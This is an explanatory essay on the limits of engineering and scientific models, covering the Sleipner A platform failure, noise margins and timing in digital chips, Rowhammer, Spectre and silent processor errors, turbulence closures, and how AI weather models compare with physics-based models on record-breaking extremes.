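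The project then sets acceptance criteria, including limits on error and minimum scores, on a scale of 0 to 4, for different kinds of evidence. For validation, a model scores 1 if its basic concept fits the problem and it compares well with the available reference information. It scores 2 if its main results match data from a sufficiently similar system, 3 if they match data from the real system in a representative environment, and 4 if all its results match the real system over the full range of operation. NASA scores data quality, verification, technical review and management of the work separately and advises against combining the scores, so a good review can't make up for missing tests. It also requires a record of the conditions in which the model has compared well with reality. This record gives the model a validity range based on measurement instead of a formula.

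ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation* criticises both standards for assessing the process more than the result. It argues that a model can comply fully and still lack any measure of error in the quantity that the decision depends on. ESRD has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells simulation software. But under NASA's own standard, projects choose their acceptance criteria, so the value of the check depends heavily on whether they choose the right quantity.

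### What safety factors absorb

Engineers also use a factor of safety to allow for errors they cannot estimate. They multiply the expected load by this number, or divide the expected strength by it, before judging whether a design is adequate. With a factor of 1.5, a shelf that has to carry 100 kg must be designed to carry 150 kg. The extra 50 kg has to cover weak material, poor workmanship, overloading and errors in the model.

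The same safety factor has to cover all of these. If the material is 10% weaker than expected and the load 10% heavier, the factor of 1.5 shrinks to 1.5 × 0.9/1.1, or 1.23. The shelf then fails if the true stress exceeds the calculated stress by more than 23%. This margin would cover the error from leaving out shear in the short steel bar, but not the error from a model that misses half the load. NASA also defines a model uncertainty factor, a correction to a model's results. Its size is based on past experience instead of data, which makes it unreliable for kinds of error that nobody has seen before.

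### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger, Norway, before fitting its deck. They heard a loud bang, water poured into one of the shafts, and within 18 minutes the structure had sunk. All 22 people on board escaped. The base broke up as it sank, and the total loss was about $700 million.

The base was a cluster of 24 large hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts. The small triangular spaces between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with water. The walls between the tricells and the dry shafts therefore had to withstand the full pressure of the sea, and one of them failed.

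The designers had calculated the forces with the finite-element method, which divides a structure into small blocks called elements, calculates how far their corners move under load, and estimates the stresses inside the blocks from those movements. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that Statoil, the platform's operator, found the model's shear forces were 47% too low where the wall failed, although the model had 23,000 elements. Later accounts put the shortfall at 43% or 45%. Statoil also found that the designers had arranged the steel reinforcement badly and had not designed the joint at the corner of the tricell separately.

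The shear force in the wall is easy to calculate by hand. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a later reconstruction, treats the wall as a beam held at both ends with water pressing evenly along it. By symmetry, each end supports half the load. The wall spans 5 m in this simplified geometry, so each end carries the pressure on 2.5 m of wall. At a depth of 65 m, that force equals the weight of about 165 tonnes per metre of wall height. A model that gave 53% of the correct value would have given about 88 tonnes.

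The wall in the reconstruction is about nine times as long as it is thick, and NAFEMS considers simple beam theory valid for it because shear adds little to how far the wall bends. With both ends clamped, shear adds about 14% to the deflection, but this doesn't affect the force calculation, which depends only on the two ends sharing the load equally. The wall still failed in shear, which shows that a length-to-thickness ratio can justify ignoring shear when predicting deflection without justifying it when predicting strength.

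The finite-element model went wrong because its elements were too few and too distorted in the critical tricell walls. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) traces the error using internal reports and interviews. The designers had made the walls thinner to save weight, then filled in the sharp corners of the tricells to shorten the walls. Shortening the walls reduced the number of elements along each one from six to four. Some elements were also skewed by 13 or 26 degrees from a rectangle, which the designers accepted because their handbook said results were generally good up to 45 degrees.

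NAFEMS tested the effect of such distortion with a simpler, two-dimensional model. When the elements were rectangular, the stress at the centre of each gave the exact average shear across the wall at that point. When they were distorted similarly to those in the Sleipner model, the shear at the same point was wrong by 48%, and using it for the end of the wall gave an error of 62%. The forces at the corners of the elements gave the correct shear however coarse the mesh was, so in the reconstruction an engineer could get the right answer from the coarse model by using these forces instead of the stresses.

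If the calculated shear was 53% of the true value, the true shear was 1.9 times the calculated one, which is more than any realistic safety factor would have covered on its own. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, explain that designers of floating concrete structures have to accept rather low safety factors because a base with very thick walls would not float. Wackers adds that confidence in the finite-element method was one reason the rules allowed lower factors under certain conditions. Confidence in detailed modelling had therefore helped reduce the margin that might have absorbed part of the model's error.

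The strength calculation was wrong as well. Collins and colleagues give these figures for the wall, in metres of water above the point of failure:

| | Depth of water |
|---|---|
| Strength predicted by the design code | 120 m |
| Strength needed for a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
| Depth the wall had to withstand safely | 70 m |
| Estimated depth at which it failed | 65 m |
| Failure depth calculated after the accident | 62 m |

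If the code's prediction of 120 m is based on the correct shear force, the wall would have passed the check even without the finite-element error. Statoil concluded that correct forces would not have been enough for a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. NAFEMS's claim that a hand calculation would have been sufficient is therefore too strong. A hand calculation would have exposed the error in the force and probably prompted a closer look at the wall, but a designer also needed a reliable estimate of the wall's strength.

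Checking a model by hand is much less effective when the model's own results determine what gets checked. Collins and colleagues explain that the software selected the critical places for engineers to check by hand. Because it underestimated the force on the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, it did not select those ends, and the manual checks missed the problem. Wackers argues that it is misleading to say the designers made a fundamental error, since they broke no clear rule and reviewed the skewed elements, and the design passed its formal quality checks. Hindsight certainly makes it easier to know which wall to examine, but Statoil found that few people had evaluated the results independently.

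A more detailed model is therefore not automatically safer than a simple one. It has more places where an error can go unnoticed, and its apparent precision can lead people to reduce their margins. The designers here specified some walls as 490 mm thick instead of 500 mm. The detail may also be in the wrong place. In this case, modelling the entire platform with the computers available left only a few elements for each wall.

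More detail did help after the accident. The 62 m in the table comes from a computer model by Collins and Vecchio that included how reinforced concrete cracks, as measured in laboratory experiments. They knew the outcome when they ran it, but the first run came within 3 m of the estimated depth of failure. In NAFEMS's reconstruction, hand calculation gave the shear exactly, but it overestimated the bending at the end of the wall by about 14% and underestimated the force along the wall by about 9%, because it treated the corner of the tricell as rigid.

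The engineers who designed the replacement could not wait for anyone to find and fix all the flaws in the software, because lost gas production was costing perhaps $1 million a day. They instead used the hand calculation methods that engineers had used for the first such platforms 20 years earlier. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure and built most of it. They also made the structure thicker, improved the corners of the tricells and carried out full-scale tests. The deck went onto the new base in April 1993.

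## Why can chip and software designers ignore most of the physics?

The engineer Edward Lee (2016), in *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, distinguishes two uses of a model. A scientist values a model for how well it matches the physical system, while an engineer values a physical system for how well it matches the model. An engineer who corrects a prediction because a steel bar sags more than beam theory predicts is using the model as a scientist would. But when a processor adds 4 and 3 and gets 6, the chip is at fault, and its owner replaces it.

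Most engineering projects use models both as scientists do, to predict how something will behave, and as engineers do, to specify what to build. The designers of Sleipner A did the first when they calculated the forces in its walls and the second when they gave the builders drawings to follow. Digital hardware is an extreme case of the second use. Lee points out that logic gates, processor instructions and simple programs are all deterministic models, in which a given starting state and input lead to exactly one behaviour. These models describe electrons moving through silicon, which takes time, uses energy and varies from chip to chip. The models hold because engineers design and test the silicon until its behaviour matches them.

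### Keeping exact voltages out of the logic

A logic-gate model has only 1s and 0s, but a real wire can have any voltage, and neighbouring wires, temperature differences and the power supply all disturb it. So designers set stricter voltage limits for the gate that sends a signal than for the gate that receives it. The difference between the two limits is the noise margin, the amount of disturbance a signal can pick up and still arrive as the right value.

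The table gives the limits for two kinds of 5-volt chip, TTL (an older type) and CMOS. The CMOS figures come from All About Circuits, an electronics teaching site.

| | TTL | CMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Highest voltage a gate may send as 0 | 0.4 V | 0.05 V |
| Highest voltage a gate must read as 0 | 0.8 V | 1.5 V |
| Lowest voltage a gate must read as 1 | 2.0 V | 3.5 V |
| Lowest voltage a gate may send as 1 | 2.4 V | 4.95 V |
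| Noise margin each way | 0.4 V | 1.45 V |

If a TTL gate sends a 0 at 0.4 V and the wire picks up 0.3 V of noise, the next gate receives 0.7 V and still reads a 0. With 0.5 V of noise, it receives 0.9 V, which is in the range between 0.8 V and 2.0 V where the manufacturer doesn't guarantee how the gate will read the signal. Some TTL parts have a wider margin than the table shows. SparkFun's *Logic Levels* gives 2.7 V as the lowest output for a 1, which raises the noise margin for a 1 to 0.7 V.

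The margin exists only when the connected parts have compatible voltage limits. The NASA Office of Logic Design describes a chip for high-reliability systems. Its clock input needs 70% of a 5 V supply, or 3.5 V, to register a 1. Many modern chips can send at most 3.3 V, so the margin is −0.2 V and the connection can fail even without noise.

Gates also have to keep noise from building up along a chain, or noise margins would not be enough. Suppose a 0 starts at 0.3 V and passes through ten gates that should keep it a 0, picking up 0.1 V on each wire. If the gates copied their input voltage, the signal would end at 1.3 V, which is neither a 0 nor a 1. But a TTL gate that receives anything up to 0.8 V sends out at most 0.4 V, so the signal never rises above 0.5 V, however long the chain. MIT OpenCourseWare states the rule that each gate's output must be slightly better than its input.

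To restore a signal in this way, a gate has to amplify differences in the middle of the voltage range. As its input rises from 0.8 V to 2.0 V, its output has to rise from at most 0.4 V to at least 2.4 V, which requires an average gain of at least 2.0/1.2, or about 1.7. MIT's *The digital abstraction*, a set of course problems, likewise states that a device whose gain never exceeds 1 cannot have a noise margin. Near the ends of the range, the gate reduces differences instead. For example, it maps all inputs from 0 to 0.8 V to outputs from 0 to 0.4 V. Gates are designed so that these small differences shrink at every step, whereas in a chaotic system they would grow.

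### Keeping exact times out of the logic

Gates also take time to respond, and until they do, their outputs can be wrong. Designers hide this with a clock. Storage units record the gates' outputs only when the clock ticks, so wrong outputs between ticks don't matter as long as every gate settles before the next tick.

Suppose the clock ticks 3 billion times a second, or every 333 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). An adder for eight binary digits gets its inputs from storage units, which take 40 picoseconds after a tick to output new values. Each column of the adder needs 30 picoseconds to pass on a carry, and the result has to be steady for 20 picoseconds before the next tick. The slowest sum takes 40 + 8 × 30 + 20, or 300 picoseconds, so the adder finishes in time. A 16-digit adder of the same design would take 540 picoseconds, so the designer would have to slow the clock, split the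 sum over two ticks or find a faster circuit.

The slowest case limits the clock speed, even if it is rare. Adding 4 and 3 produces no carries, so it takes only 90 picoseconds. Adding 127 and 1 sends a carry through the whole adder. If the clock ticked every 185 picoseconds, 4 + 3 would still give 7, but the carry in 127 + 1 would get through only four columns in time and the result would be 112. Before a chip goes into production, design software adds up the delays along its paths and flags any path that is too slow. Programmers can then rely on the result without knowing the delays.

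### Where designers still work from the physics

Chip designers build most digital circuits from standard cells, small groups of transistors that each perform one function, such as an AND gate. Specialists simulate the transistors in each type of cell at various temperatures, supply voltages and loads, and record the cell's delay, or how long it takes to respond, in tables. Other engineers use these tables to design chips with billions of transistors. They can ignore most of the physics because the specialists have already worked out its effects once for each type of cell.

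This approach works much less well for analogue circuits, such as those that amplify the signal from a microphone. The exact voltage carries the information, so a circuit has no set of permitted values to restore it to, and each stage passes on the noise from the previous stage and adds some of its own. In radio circuits, a wire may also be too long, compared with the wavelength, to have the same voltage along its whole length.

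Engineers also go back to the physics to find faults. *Why Abstractions Exist (and When They Break)*, an essay for electronics engineers, compares a simplified model to a contract with conditions. An engineer can treat a voltage regulator as a 3.3 V source only while its input voltage, load and temperature stay within limits. Two circuits that a diagram shows as independent may share a return path for their current, so that switching in one disturbs measurements in the other. A simulation that leaves out the shared path will miss the disturbance too. The essay advises adding the one or two details that matter instead of abandoning the simplified model, because an engineer who tries to reason about every component at once will be overwhelmed.

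Engineers also work in different directions for different tasks on the same circuit board. According to *Choosing the Right Level to Think At*, an essay from the same site, they normally design from the top down, deciding what the device has to do, dividing it into blocks and only then picking components. An engineer who picks an amplifier before knowing how fast the block must be and how much noise it can tolerate may end up designing around that amplifier's limits.

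To bring up a new board, or get it working for the first time, engineers start at the lowest level. They check the power supply, then the clock, then the reset circuit, and run software last. They work in this order because each level depends on the ones below, and nobody has yet shown that any part of the board works. If they ran the software first and nothing happened, the fault could be anywhere, so checking the supply, clock and reset first leaves far fewer possible causes.

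Debugging a board that used to work also usually starts with its high-level behavior. When a motor doesn't spin, the essay recommends first checking whether its driver board receives the right commands, and only later whether a particular capacitor charges. Each high-level measurement can rule out faults in a large part of the circuit. An engineer who already suspects a fragile component can reasonably start with that component instead.

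### Memory rows that disturb each other

Programmers assume that a value in memory stays the same until a program changes it. The main memory of most computers, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. But *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises the team's 2014 experiments, which showed that reading one row many times can drain charge from the rows beside it and change their data. Such errors occurred in 110 of 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014, including every module from 2012 and 2013.

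The fault, known as Rowhammer, also undermines security, because operating systems assume that one program can't alter another's memory. *PRACtical* (2025) attributes the fault to shrinking cells and smaller noise margins between them. Ordinary factory tests could easily miss it. Kim and colleagues estimated that finding every such error would take days or weeks of testing per module.

Manufacturers responded as Lee's engineer would, by trying to make the hardware fit the model in which reading data leaves nearby data unchanged. *Retrospective* (2023), which looks back on the discovery, says that the industry changed memory chips, their controllers and the standards for both. But the problem grew as cells shrank, and chips from 2018–2020 can fail after about a tenth as many activations as chips from 2012–2013. In 2025, Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*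 reported that protections in current DDR5 memory were insufficient and that the problem was still widespread. The experiment behind this broad conclusion covered only 15 devices, all from SK Hynix, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*. Google helped write a new standard under which memory counts each row's activations and raises an alert when the count gets too high, but the systems then in use did not support it.

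Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025), in *ColumnDisturb*, found a related fault that reaches much further. In tests of 216 DDR4 chips and four of another type, activity in one row could disturb cells along the columns that cross it, in up to 3,072 rows. The fault occurred in chips from all three major makers, and newer chips were more vulnerable. The errors usually took longer to appear than the normal time between refreshes, but in one module they appeared after 63.6 milliseconds, just within that time. The researchers estimate that refreshing memory often enough to prevent such errors in future chips would cut throughput by 42% and raise energy use by 68%. Refreshing only the vulnerable rows would reduce the throughput loss to about 12% and the energy increase to about 18%.

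No single number safely summarises how much disturbance a chip tolerates. *DiscoRD* (2026) found that measuring a chip's lowest threshold once and applying it to all its rows can still let several errors through. Although people designed these chips, researchers study their faults much as biologists study organisms. Yüksel and colleagues had to work out the physical layout of the rows by experiment, and *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) compares measurements on real chips with models of the devices inside them to explain behaviour that no designer intended.

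### Timing that the programmer's model leaves out

Lee notes that in all widely used programming languages, whether a program runs correctly does not depend on how long it takes, so hardware designers can make processors faster without anyone having to rewrite software. One way they do this is speculative execution, in which the processor predicts the outcome of a choice in the program and works ahead, then discards the work if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work does not affect the program's results, but it can change which data the processor keeps in fast memory, and so how long later operations take.

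In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of weaknesses in which these timing differences can reveal secret data. Spectre broke the assumption that discarded work leaves no trace that another program could use. Rowhammer affects some memory modules more than others, but Spectre results from a processor's design, so it affects every chip with that design. The first disclosure covered processors from Intel and AMD and designs from Arm, which together accounted for most computers and phones.

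Spectre doesn't fit Lee's contrast neatly. The affected processors gave the results that their specification required, so in that sense neither the thing nor the model was wrong, but the model left out time, which turned out to matter. Time can also matter without an attacker. In a computer-controlled aircraft, a correct command that arrives late may be useless, and Lee argues that all the usual levels of description have failed the aircraft's designer because they leave out timing. He proposes processors with controllable timing, so that designers can specify timing and require the hardware to match it.

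### Processors that miscalculate

Software engineers usually assume that a processor either calculates correctly or fails in a way that stops the program. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that this assumption doesn't hold in Google's data centres. It estimates that about 5,000 in every million processors and similar chips have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, against an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million give wrong answers without any warning. This rate of silent errors ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and newer generations were not clearly better. Meta (2025) also reports silent errors in about one device in a thousand.

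A one-in-a-thousand risk of a faulty chip is easy to ignore for someone with one computer, but a company that trains a neural network on 16,000 chips should expect about 16 faulty ones. The defective processors that Mitra and colleagues tested typically produced one wrong output per 1,200 hours of checking, or about every 50 days. These figures do not measure how many results are wrong in practice. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) notes that no public data exist on how many program runs are corrupted in large fleets of computers.

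The adder shows why such defects are hard to catch. Its slowest sum takes 300 of the 333 picoseconds available. Suppose a defect adds 25 picoseconds to one column. The slowest sum now takes 325 picoseconds, so the chip still passes every test. Later, a dip in the supply voltage slows all the gates by 5%. The sum now takes 341 picoseconds and comes out wrong, while an adder without the defect would have taken 315. The error appears only if a carry passes through that column during the dip, so the same sum may be right a moment later.

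In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) used this inconsistency to find faulty machines. They modified ordinary programs to carry out an instruction twice with the same inputs and compare the results. Their tests found 100 faulty servers among more than 3,000 that Google suspected or had confirmed to be defective. Comparing the repeated results caught 39% more faulty servers than checking the final output of the same programs. Only one of the faulty servers they analysed failed when they tested an instruction by itself. The processor's earlier activity predicted errors better than the instruction or its inputs did, but a programmer's model leaves out most of that activity.

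Engineers tend to look for such faults at the wrong level. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors that ByteDance had used to train language models. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved point, and the loss shot up in six, at different steps. A software bug would normally have caused the jump at the same step each time. ByteDance's engineers often spent days or weeks searching the code before they suspected a chip, and standard hardware tests missed over 60% of the defective chips. The company now repeats the failed calculation exactly on other machines and looks for the first point where the results differ.

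The cause of the fault in many of these chips is still unclear. Zheng and colleagues blame gradual wear from heavy use, because 40% of their faults appeared around a year after installation. Mitra and colleagues attribute most of theirs to manufacturing defects, some of which take time to show. Both groups could be right about different chips, and 23 is a small sample. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to the makers, who cannot reproduce the fault in 36% of those cases. Engineers can replace a chip without knowing what is wrong with it, but they need to know that to design a better test.

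### Systems that nobody built to a specification

Programmers can work at a high level because other engineers have worked hard on noise margins, clocks, cell tables and tests, and still step in whenever one of these fails. Organisms have no design specification, and even for a chip, which has one, it is hard to work out the design from the parts, as researchers found when they tried to reverse-engineer a microprocessor with the methods of neuroscience.

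A trained neural network benefits only partly from this effort. Because it runs on digital hardware, its weights and activations are almost always exactly what the arithmetic gives. But training a network to lower its loss does not require a group of units to have one function, keep its signals within agreed limits or leave other groups undisturbed. Some networks may develop such groups anyway, but researchers have to establish that by experiment. Until they do, they are in the position of Lee's scientist, and if a simple description doesn't match the network, the description is wrong.

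## Why do turbulence, weather and materials need several levels at once?

Chip designers keep exact voltages out of the logic by building circuits in which small disturbances die away, but nobody can design a river or the wind this way. When a fluid moves fast enough, its flow becomes turbulent, and large swirls, or eddies, break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn. Frisch and Orszag (1990) explain that such flows are hard to study because eddies of many sizes matter, from the large ones where energy enters the flow to the small ones where friction turns it into heat. If a modeller averages away every eddy below a certain size, the largest missing eddies are almost as big as the smallest remaining ones and exchange energy with them.

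Engineers can still ignore the molecules, because even the smallest eddies in a strong wind are around 0.1 mm across, more than a thousand times the distance an air molecule travels between collisions. But the eddies themselves come in every size from there up to the largest, which can be a kilometre across.

### The cost of resolving every eddy

Direct numerical simulation solves the equations of fluid flow on a grid fine enough to capture the smallest eddies. Its cost depends on the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U and L are the speed and size of the largest eddies and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. An argument that goes back to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in 1941 gives the size of the smallest eddies, and the cost follows from that:

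- The largest eddies have a kinetic energy of about U² per kilogram and lose most of it in the time they take to turn over, about L/U. Energy therefore passes down to smaller eddies at a rate ε of about U³/L.
- The size η of the smallest eddies depends only on ε and ν. The only combination of the two that gives a length is (ν³/ε)^(1/4).
- Putting U³/L in place of ε gives L/η = Re^(3/4). The grid needs about this many points in each of three directions, or Re^(9/4) in total.
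- The fluid should not cross more than about one grid cell per time step, so a step can last at most η/U. Following the flow for a time L/U then takes L/η steps, or Re^(3/4).

The total amount of computation is the number of grid points times the number of steps, which is Re³. The table shows this for air stirred by a fan and for wind blowing over a hill. The values are rough because they leave out constant factors.

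| | Fan: 1 m eddies at 1.5 m/s | Hill: 100 m eddies at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds number | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Largest eddy divided by smallest | 5,600 | 1 million |
| Grid points | 180 billion | 10¹⁸ |
| Time steps | 5,600 | 1 million |
| Grid-point updates | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |

The Reynolds number is a thousand times higher for the hill than for the fan, and simulating the hill takes a billion times as much computation. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second and needed 1,000 operations for each update would simulate the fan in one second and the hill in about 30 years. A computer a thousand times faster could only handle a Reynolds number ten times higher in the same time.

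In 1970, the engineer Howard Emmons judged that computing turbulent flows directly would take too many operations for the foreseeable future. The National Research Council's *Research Directions in Computational Mechanics* (1991) notes that the first direct simulations, of wind-tunnel flows at moderate Reynolds numbers, came within a year. By 2004, according to *Creation of the Whorled*, the engineer P. K. Yeung's team was using up to 8 billion grid points and matching or exceeding the Reynolds numbers of many laboratory experiments. By the rule above, that many points are enough for a Reynolds number of about 25,000. Emmons's judgement therefore proved wrong for laboratory flows but still holds for the wind over a hill.

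### Why averages need a closure

For most practical flows, engineers compute averages. This is difficult because the equations of motion multiply velocities together, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. If the wind blows at 8 m/s half the time and 12 m/s the other half, its average speed is 10 m/s. The square of that average is 100, but the average of the squared speeds is (64 + 144)/2, or 104. An equation for the average wind has to include the extra 4, which can't be calculated from the average speed alone because a steady wind of 10 m/s has the same average speed and no extra term.

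An engineer can write another equation for the extra term, but CliMA's *turbulence closures*, a guide from a climate-modelling project, explains that this equation contains averages of three fluctuations multiplied together. An equation for those would contain averages of four, and so on. At some point the engineer has to stop adding equations and use a closure, an approximate rule that represents what the model does not resolve.

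The most common closures treat the missing eddies as extra viscosity, because eddies mix fast and slow fluid much as molecules do. In the k–ε model, which many engineers use, this eddy viscosity is 0.09k²/ε, where k is the energy of the fluctuations per kilogram and ε is the rate at which they lose it. If k is 1 m²/s² and ε is 1 m²/s³, the eddy viscosity is 0.09 m²/s, about 6,000 times the viscosity of air itself. The constant 0.09 comes from experiments. In simple flows along a wall, the turbulent stress divided by the fluid's density is about 0.3 times k, and the model reproduces this if the constant is 0.3², or 0.09. The model has four more constants, which its developers also chose to match simple flows.

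Large-eddy simulation needs a closure only for the eddies too small for its grid. In the oldest such closure, the eddy viscosity is proportional to the square of a constant. Theory gives about 0.17 for turbulence far from any wall, but modellers found that about 0.1 works better in a channel. Because the constant is squared, using the theoretical value in a channel makes the eddy viscosity almost three times too large.

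| | Direct simulation | Large-eddy simulation | Reynolds-averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it resolves | Every eddy | Eddies larger than the grid spacing | Only the average flow |
| What the closure supplies | Nothing | The effect of the smaller eddies | The effect of all eddies |
| Where the constants come from | Measured viscosity of the fluid | Partly theory, partly tests | Mostly experiments on simple flows |
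| Typical users | Researchers, often to test closures | Researchers and engineers studying gusts, noise or combustion | Engineers designing aircraft, cars and pumps |
| Where it fails | High Reynolds numbers, because of cost | Near walls, where the important eddies are small | Stalled wings and strongly swirling flows |

The flow over a stalled wing separates from the surface and forms large eddies that depend on the wing's shape. Reynolds-averaged models fail there because their constants come from flows without such eddies. Engineers sometimes use a Reynolds-averaged model close to the wing and large-eddy simulation further away. They then need a rule for the border, because one side simulates eddies and the other models only their average effect.

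### Clouds smaller than a grid cell

Weather forecasters face the same problem on a larger scale. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading physics-based models. Its detailed single forecast, HRES, has grid points about 10 km apart, but a fair-weather cloud may be only 1 km wide. Meteorologists call a closure for processes too small for the grid a parametrisation.

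One simple rule estimates cloud cover from humidity. Cloud forms at a relative humidity of about 100%, but humidity usually varies within a grid cell, so a cell that averages 90% can still contain cloud. The rule sets the cloudy fraction of the cell to 1 − √((1 − H)/(1 − H₀)), where H is the average humidity and H₀ is the average humidity at which the first cloud appears. If H is 90% and H₀ is 80%, clouds cover 29% of the cell. If H₀ is 70%, they cover 42%. Modellers usually adjust H₀ until the results resemble observed clouds, so this part of a physics-based model is fitted to observations.

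Convection, in which warm, damp air rises in narrow columns, needs a more elaborate scheme. The scheme first checks whether air lifted from near the ground would stay warmer than its surroundings and so keep rising. If so, it estimates how much air rises, how much of the surrounding air mixes in, and how much heat and water the rising air leaves at each height. Many schemes set the strength of the convection by assuming that it removes this instability within a fixed time, such as an hour.

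The difficulty remains even on a finer grid with points a few kilometres apart, because the model resolves large thunderstorms but not smaller clouds. A convection scheme that assumes all rising columns of air are much narrower than a grid cell may count the same storm twice, but without a scheme the model leaves out the smaller clouds.

Some modellers have tried to replace these rules with neural networks. The climate scientist Gavin (2026) reports in *AI and climate modeling update* that these hybrids are still mostly experimental and are progressing more slowly than expected. The learned parts sometimes give nonsensical results or make the simulation unstable, and they are awkward to connect to climate models written in Fortran, an older programming language.

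### Forecasts without the equations of motion

Replacing the whole forecasting model with a neural network has worked much better. Developers train the network on a record of past weather, usually ERA5, which ECMWF produced by combining decades of observations with its physics-based model. The network takes in the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state several hours later, and then uses that prediction as the next input. Developers don't give it the equations of motion or a rule for clouds. The trained network can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer. Most learned models still depend on physics-based ones for their training data and for the estimate of current weather that starts each forecast.

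On average, learned models now often forecast better than physics-based ones. But a warning service needs good forecasts of extreme weather, which contributes little to an average. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on records. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a grid point went beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can set many records because it covers many grid points.

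Across all weather in 2020, every learned model except Pangu-Weather predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit at each place. This pattern was much weaker in HRES. The results were similar for 2018, and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that ran on the same starting data as HRES.

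Studies of single events have given mixed results for learned models. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues cite research from 2025 that found these models better than HRES at forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones, but worse than operational physics-based forecasts at predicting their strength. Learned models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. GraphCast also predicted Dubai's record rainfall in 2024 well. It may have learned from similar storms elsewhere. That would fit with *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which found that learned models can apply what they learn in one region to another.

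### Do learned models really do worse on records?

Checking forecasts only on days that broke a record never penalises false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted extreme heat every day would do well. To address this, Zhang and colleagues added other tests, including one that covered only events where the forecasts themselves exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models with HRES on record-breaking weather in 2022 and found that the choice of score affected which did best. HRES tended to do best on scores that count only the records that occurred, while the learned models generally did better on scores that also count false alarms.

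The ranking can change because the scores penalise misses and false alarms differently. Suppose a place's record is 40°C. On one day the forecast is 38°C and the temperature reaches 42°C, so the forecast misses a record. On another day the forecast is 42°C but the temperature reaches only 38°C, which is a false alarm. Squared error on record days alone gives the miss a penalty of 16 and the false alarm none. One of the weighted scores that Biegert and colleagues used gives the miss 4 and the false alarm 12. The learned models' errors were mainly misses and HRES's were mainly false alarms, so each does well on the score that penalises its own kind of error less. Neither score is right for everyone. A city where people would die in an unannounced heatwave should worry more about misses than a city where the only harm would be opening cooling centres unnecessarily.

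Biegert and colleagues also found that the differences in score came mainly from forecasts being systematically too high or too low, and much less from how well the models distinguish likely records from unlikely ones. A user with enough past forecasts can partly correct these systematic errors.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, make a different objection, that comparing single-forecast AI models with HRES confuses the type of forecast with its quality. Developers usually train a single-forecast AI model to minimise squared error, which rewards it for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a record 42°C and a 70% chance of 34°C. The best forecast by squared error is 36.4°C, so even a model with the correct probabilities would not predict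 a record. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so its forecast would be near 42°C or near 34°C.

Averaging explains why the learned models predict too few records, but not why their errors are larger on record days. On a day that reaches 42°C, the average forecast is wrong by 5.6°C. A single simulation that is right three times in ten and predicts 34°C otherwise has a root mean square error of 6.7°C, which is worse. The gap in error between the learned models and HRES was also widest at short lead times, when the range of possible outcomes is narrow and averaging should matter least. HRES must therefore have some other advantage on record days. It may predict high temperatures too readily, as its false alarms suggest, or the learned models' averages may be too low in unprecedented weather, as Zhang and colleagues believe.

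Comparing probabilities with probabilities avoids this problem. Physics-based centres run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and newer learned models also produce many forecasts. Wessel and colleagues compared two such learned models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's 50-forecast ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. Because forecasting centres rarely issue raw results, they also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble statistically corrected using its errors from 2018 and 2019. The first two rows of the table give the reduction in error relative to the raw ensemble for forecasts three days ahead. The last row covers lead times from half a day to five days.

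| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Corrected ECMWF | Raw ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in error, all temperatures | 25% | 17% | 14% | – |
| Reduction in error, probability of a heat record | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The raw ensemble completely missed far more records, but a simple correction reduced its misses to the level of the learned models. The corrected ensemble then predicted records more often than they occurred. The learned models predicted them at roughly the right frequency.

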